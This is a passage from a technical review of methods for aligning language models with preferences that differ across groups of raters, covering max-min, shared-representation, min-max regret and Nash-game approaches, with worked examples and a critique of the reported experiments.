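A form of the expectation-maximisation algorithm finds the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one under which her recorded choices are jointly most probable. It then refits each model to the comparisons of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Suppose one model gives each of a rater's five choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.4. The joint probabilities are 0.168 and 0.010, so she clearly belongs with the first. A single choice would be weak evidence, so the method needs several comparisons per rater and a record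 of who made them.

The policy then solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

In each training round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and takes one reinforcement learning step to increase that group's reward.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded reviews, while the max-min version produced positive, short ones. This is an easy case, because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment. A short, positive review could please both groups, whereas no response to the parent's prompt could please everybody.

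The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with conflicting instructions. As the ratio of majority to minority raters rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 then used each group's preferences to judge how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. These are the results for the pair of groups with the largest gains.

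| Training | Win rate, majority group | Win rate, minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Compared with the 10:1 model, the minority's win rate is 33% higher in relative terms and the average of the two groups is 17% higher. On two other pairs of groups, the minority's gains are 22% and 23%.

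However, the paper describes the raters used for clustering as evenly split and reports only one max-min model for each pair of groups. The fairer baseline is therefore probably the single reward trained at 1:1, and against that the minority's largest gain falls to 15%. The test also used only 50 prompts, and if each win rate is based on about 50 judgements, chance could easily move it by seven percentage points. The experiment is better evidence that pooled rewards fail small groups than it is for any particular size of improvement.

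### When the worst-served group is also small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of 1% to 20%. MaxMin-RLHF served smaller minorities worse, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority reached about 20%. The objective does not depend on group size, but MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward from that group's comparisons alone, so the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% group supplies 100, and its error bound is about ten times the bound for the full dataset. Training then optimizes the model for a poor estimate of what the group wants.

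Their remedy is to let groups share what they have in common. They write the parameters of group $u$'s reward as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u,$$

where here $w_u$ is a short list of weights that add up to 1. The columns of the matrix $B$ describe traits such as clarity or brevity, which training learns from everybody's comparisons. The weights say how much the group cares about each trait. If a reward has 4,000 parameters and there are ten traits, a small group's comparisons have to settle nine free numbers instead of 4,000.

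Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The bound can hold only if each group supplies enough comparisons to determine its own weights, because data from other people can't show what a group cares about if that group supplies none. Sharing also helps least with a preference that nobody else has. If only a 1% group cares whether a response respects a particular religious custom, training could learn that trait only from that group's raters.

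In experiments on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, the shared method achieved a higher average score for the minority than MaxMin-RLHF and a win rate up to 20% higher. The advantage was greatest for small minorities, as the theory predicts.

The max-min objective needs extra data to identify which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues find that the number of additional comparisons grows with the inverse fourth power of a gap between the groups, so halving the gap requires sixteen times as many. The gap is the difference in how widely each group's reward would spread a policy over different responses, and in their analysis the group with the lowest reward has the widest spread. A group that is nearly indifferent between responses also has a wide spread, so the rule may prioritize people who care very little.

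### Comparing each group with the best it could have had

That odd result points to a problem with identifying the lowest reward. Comparisons do not reveal where a group's reward scale begins, so they cannot show which group's reward is lowest. Mukherjee and colleagues address this by assuming that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, with no constant term. This assumption makes the calculation well defined but gives the developer no new information about the raters.

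Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, measure each group's regret instead:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*_k}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\pi^*_k$ is the policy that would suit group $k$ best. Any constant added to the group's rewards appears in both terms and cancels. The min-max regret rule minimizes the largest regret of any group, again with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

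In the colour and job examples, every group's favourite is worth 1, so regret is 1 minus the benefit. The regret rule therefore picks the same policies as the max-min rule, with largest regrets of $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac12$ respectively. The two rules can pick different policies when some groups have less to gain. With the rhyming response available, splitting the output between the secular and religious responses leaves those two groups with a regret of 0.5 each and the hard-to-please 1% with 0.2. The regret rule therefore gives the rhyming response none of the output, while the max-min rule gave it 71%.

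The table covers the earlier case in which the choice matters three times as much to religious raters as to secular ones. It shows how often each rule gives the secular response, along with the ratio Brodkey and colleagues use to measure group distortion.

| What the rule compares across groups | Unwelcome response worth 0 | Welcome response worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (max-min) | 75% | 25% |
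| Regret | 25% | 25% |
| Ratio of best to actual benefit | 50% | Meaningless |

When a rule uses regret, the starting point does not matter. The theorem of Shirali and colleagues, which allows only weighted sums of rewards, does not apply to regret, because regret compares the response given with the best one available to the group. The developer must therefore exclude harmful responses before calculating any group's best policy. Otherwise, a group that wanted a harmful response would have a large regret and pull the model towards giving it.

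Min-max regret still compares the sizes of the groups' losses, which are hard to infer from pairwise comparisons. Suppose religious raters choose their preferred response 90% of the time and secular raters choose theirs 75% of the time. The fitted reward gaps are 2.2 and 1.1, so min-max regret produces the religious raters' preferred response two thirds of the time. That is reasonable if the religious raters care more, but not if the secular raters were just in a hurry. Like the max-min rule, min-max regret also does not depend on how many raters a group has.

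In training, Chidambaram and colleagues use a form of expectation-maximisation in which a rater can belong partly to several groups. The rater with joint probabilities of 0.168 and 0.010 would count as 94% a member of the first group and 6% a member of the second, if the groups were equally large. They train a policy for each group with DPO and estimate regrets directly from the policies' probabilities. They then train a final policy, starting with equal weight on all groups. After every few batches, the algorithm increases the weight of the groups with the most regret.

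They tested this on survey questions with simulated raters from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%).

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 |
| Picking one of the groups' policies at random | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 |
| Min-max regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |

A regret of zero means that the group did at least as well as under the policy trained for it. The worst-served group was the second largest, so a developer who protected only the smallest country would have missed it. On a second dataset of invented personalities, the largest regret fell from 4.14 with ordinary DPO to 3.44, a much smaller improvement than on the first. The benchmarks in both tests are learned policies, and a poor benchmark makes a group's regret look smaller than it is. Chidambaram and colleagues also warn that the clustering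 depends on its starting point and assumes a limited number of distinct types.

Brodkey and colleagues make a related point about Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method that minimises the largest training loss of any group. A group whose members disagree may have a high loss that no policy can reduce much, while another group with a lower loss can be far from the best it could have had.

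### Protecting groups inside the Nash game

All these methods start from rewards. One might hope to keep NLHF's game and simply demand that the equilibrium policy be unbeatable within every group. On the parent's prompt this is impossible with a single policy. Only a policy that always gives the secular response is unbeatable among secular raters, and only one that always gives the religious response is unbeatable among religious ones. The best a shared policy can do for both is

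$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \min_{\pi'} \; P_g(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

which leads to a 50/50 split. Its guarantee is that each group prefers the policy to any rival at least a quarter of the time, half of what ordinary NLHF guarantees to the population.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* comes close to this objective by a different method. It adds to the game an adversary that can change the pairwise percentages within a budget, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate. Suppose, to simplify, that the adversary can move any percentage by up to five points. On a 60/40 prompt, the secular response still wins and the minority gets nothing. On a 52/48 prompt, the adversary can reverse the majority, and the safest policy gives the minority's response 30% of the time. If the adversary could replace the raters with any mixture of the groups, the result would be the 50/50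 split. The method is designed for errors in the percentages, so with a small budget it protects minorities only on prompts where they make up nearly half of the raters.

NLHF scores a response by its average win rate against the opponent's responses. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (May 2026) instead uses a risk-sensitive game, which gives more weight to bad results. One of the paper's measures, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst results, such as the worst third.

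The paper objects that NLHF can't distinguish a divisive response from a broadly acceptable one, but the paper's main method doesn't either, because it starts from win rates already averaged over raters. In the colour example, suppose the opponent gives each colour a third of the time. Red then wins 63% on average and blue 57%. In the worst third of cases, however, red wins 40% (against blue) and blue wins 50% (against itself). The method's caution therefore favours blue, which the two outnumbered raters rank last.

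With only two responses, caution makes no difference. On the parent's prompt, the secular response wins 50% of the time against itself and 60% against the religious one, while the religious response wins 40% against the secular one and 50% against itself. The secular response therefore leads by ten points whichever response the opponent gives. The paper's risk measures preserve constant gaps like this, so the minority's share at a given penalty is the same as under ordinary NLHF.

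The paper's general formula can score each response by its results with different sets of annotators and emphasise the worst. On the parent's prompt, the secular response's worst group is the religious raters, who prefer it $0.5p$ of the time when the opponent gives it with probability $p$. The religious response scores $0.5(1-p)$ with its worst group, the secular raters. Whichever response the opponent gives more often has the higher score, so self-play would reinforce it. Without a penalty, always giving the secular response, always giving the religious response and giving each half the time are all equilibria. The formula finds the worst group separately for each response, so a policy gets no credit for serving one group with one response and the other group with another.

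The experiments used levels of harm as their groups, so they did not test this with raters. Weighting the severe levels more heavily improved results on them, though less consistently than caution about the opponent's responses did. Across five versions of the main method, the average improvement on the worst quarter of prompts ranged from 0.2 to 5.0 percentage points. The scores of the cautious models' responses also varied less, which is good for safety, but a model that had settled on the majority's answer would show low variation too.

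*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to more than two players and claims to capture varied preferences better. The additional players are policies, not groups of raters, so adding them doesn't guarantee anything to a particular group. The paper's evidence comes from benchmarks of instruction-following, preference alignment and reasoning, which don't provide such a guarantee either.

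Brodkey and colleagues obtain a guarantee for every named group within a preference game by letting the policy depend on who the user is. They define a policy's exploitability in a group as the largest average margin by which any fixed rival beats it among the group's members. A single policy that gives the secular response with probability $p$ has an exploitability of $p$ among religious raters and $1-p$ among secular ones. A policy that depends on the user's group can bring both to zero.

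Overlapping groups make this harder. A religious doctor, for example, may belong to two groups. The algorithm keeps one lottery and one weight for each group, and gives each user a weighted mixture of her groups' lotteries. After each comparison, it raises the weight of any lottery that would have beaten the mixture and lowers the weight of any that would have lost. The total weight stays bounded because a mixture only ties with itself. If a lottery kept beating the mixture, its weight would eventually exceed that bound, so no lottery can keep winning for long.

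The guarantee applies to one prompt with a fixed list of candidate responses, and it needs more comparisons as the list grows. The number of comparisons is proportional to the number of responses minus one if the algorithm chooses which pairs to show raters, or to the number of possible pairs if the pairs are random. For 100 candidates, these factors are 99 and 4,950. If nobody names a minority as a group, the guarantee protects it only through the larger groups it belongs to.
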